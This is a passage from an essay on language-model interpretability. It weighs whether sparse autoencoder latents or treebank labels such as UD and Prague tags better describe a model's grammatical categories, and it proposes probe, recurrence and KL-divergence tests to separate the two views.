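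Grammatical categories could behave similarly. If nouns occupy a space with many dimensions, SAEs trained with different seeds might divide it into different latents that together span the same space. This would also fit the finding that dense probes outperform latents on part-of-speech tags.

But this account can excuse almost any failure. A probe trained on labels is fitted to find whatever combination of directions separates them, and the model may never use that combination as a unit. Probes can recover the first letter of a word, as well as two conflicting heads for the same prepositional phrase. A successful dense probe shows that the SAE has lost or scattered some information. Blaming the SAE for missing a category also requires evidence that the language model uses that category.

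One way to test how much of the mismatch comes from the SAE is to change the SAE while keeping the language model fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near duplicates, and built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. They did not score it against a treebank, but if it matched treebank categories much better, that would show that the original mismatch came from SAE training.

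### Tests that would separate the positions

Of the main tests, researchers have run only the comparison between dense probes and latents on treebank categories, and only for English part-of-speech tags. The comparison would be more informative if it covered competing schemes. In a Czech model, for example, one could train dense probes for the Prague pronouns and the UD determiners. If the dense probe did well on a category and the latents did badly, the SAE would be the likely problem. If the probe and the latents both did well on the Prague category and badly on the UD one, the UD label would be a poor standard for that model.

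Another test is whether the same non-standard grouping recurs across seeds, dictionary sizes and models. Paulo and Belrose, and separately Gerasimov and colleagues, have tested recurrence for latents in general, including several models and sizes, but they matched latents only between SAEs trained on the same model. Leask and colleagues studied dictionary size and found no convergence on a single list of latents. No one appears to have tested a particular grammatical grouping this way, and the latent for objects and prepositional nouns comes from a single SAE for Pythia 70M. Directions in two language models aren't directly comparable, so a test across models would have to compare which words in a treebank the latents fire on.

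Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities among those SAEs are weaker evidence than they appear. SAEs of the same design also share biases. If frequent nouns get their own latents, a noun latent might fail to activate on *dog* with every seed, but that would not make "nouns except *dog*" a better category than "noun". Comparing several SAE designs would help rule out a shared bias.

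Recurrence does seem to depend on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed.

The test that matters most for the claim that latents have better categories is whether they predict the model's behavior better than treebank labels do. No one appears to have run it. The closest result is the finding that models mark plural nouns and treat the singular as the default, but that study didn't compare how well this description and the treebank's labels predict behavior. A direct comparison could sort nouns into groups and calculate

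error = average of KL(pᵢ, p̄ᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model's next-word distribution after noun i, p̄ᵢ is the average distribution for the noun's group, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The grouping with the lower error on new text would be the better predictor. Because more groups usually mean less error, both groupings should have the same number. For example, Hanna and Mueller's latent puts objects with prepositional nouns and leaves subjects separate. UD puts subjects and objects together as core arguments and separates them from most prepositional phrases that modify a verb.

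The latent's grouping would probably do much better in this comparison, because a verb often follows a subject but seldom follows an object or a prepositional noun. UD's grouping might better predict other behavior, such as which noun the model links to a later pronoun. If so, neither grouping would be better in general, and choosing which behavior to measure would raise the same problem Croft sees in choosing tests for a word class.
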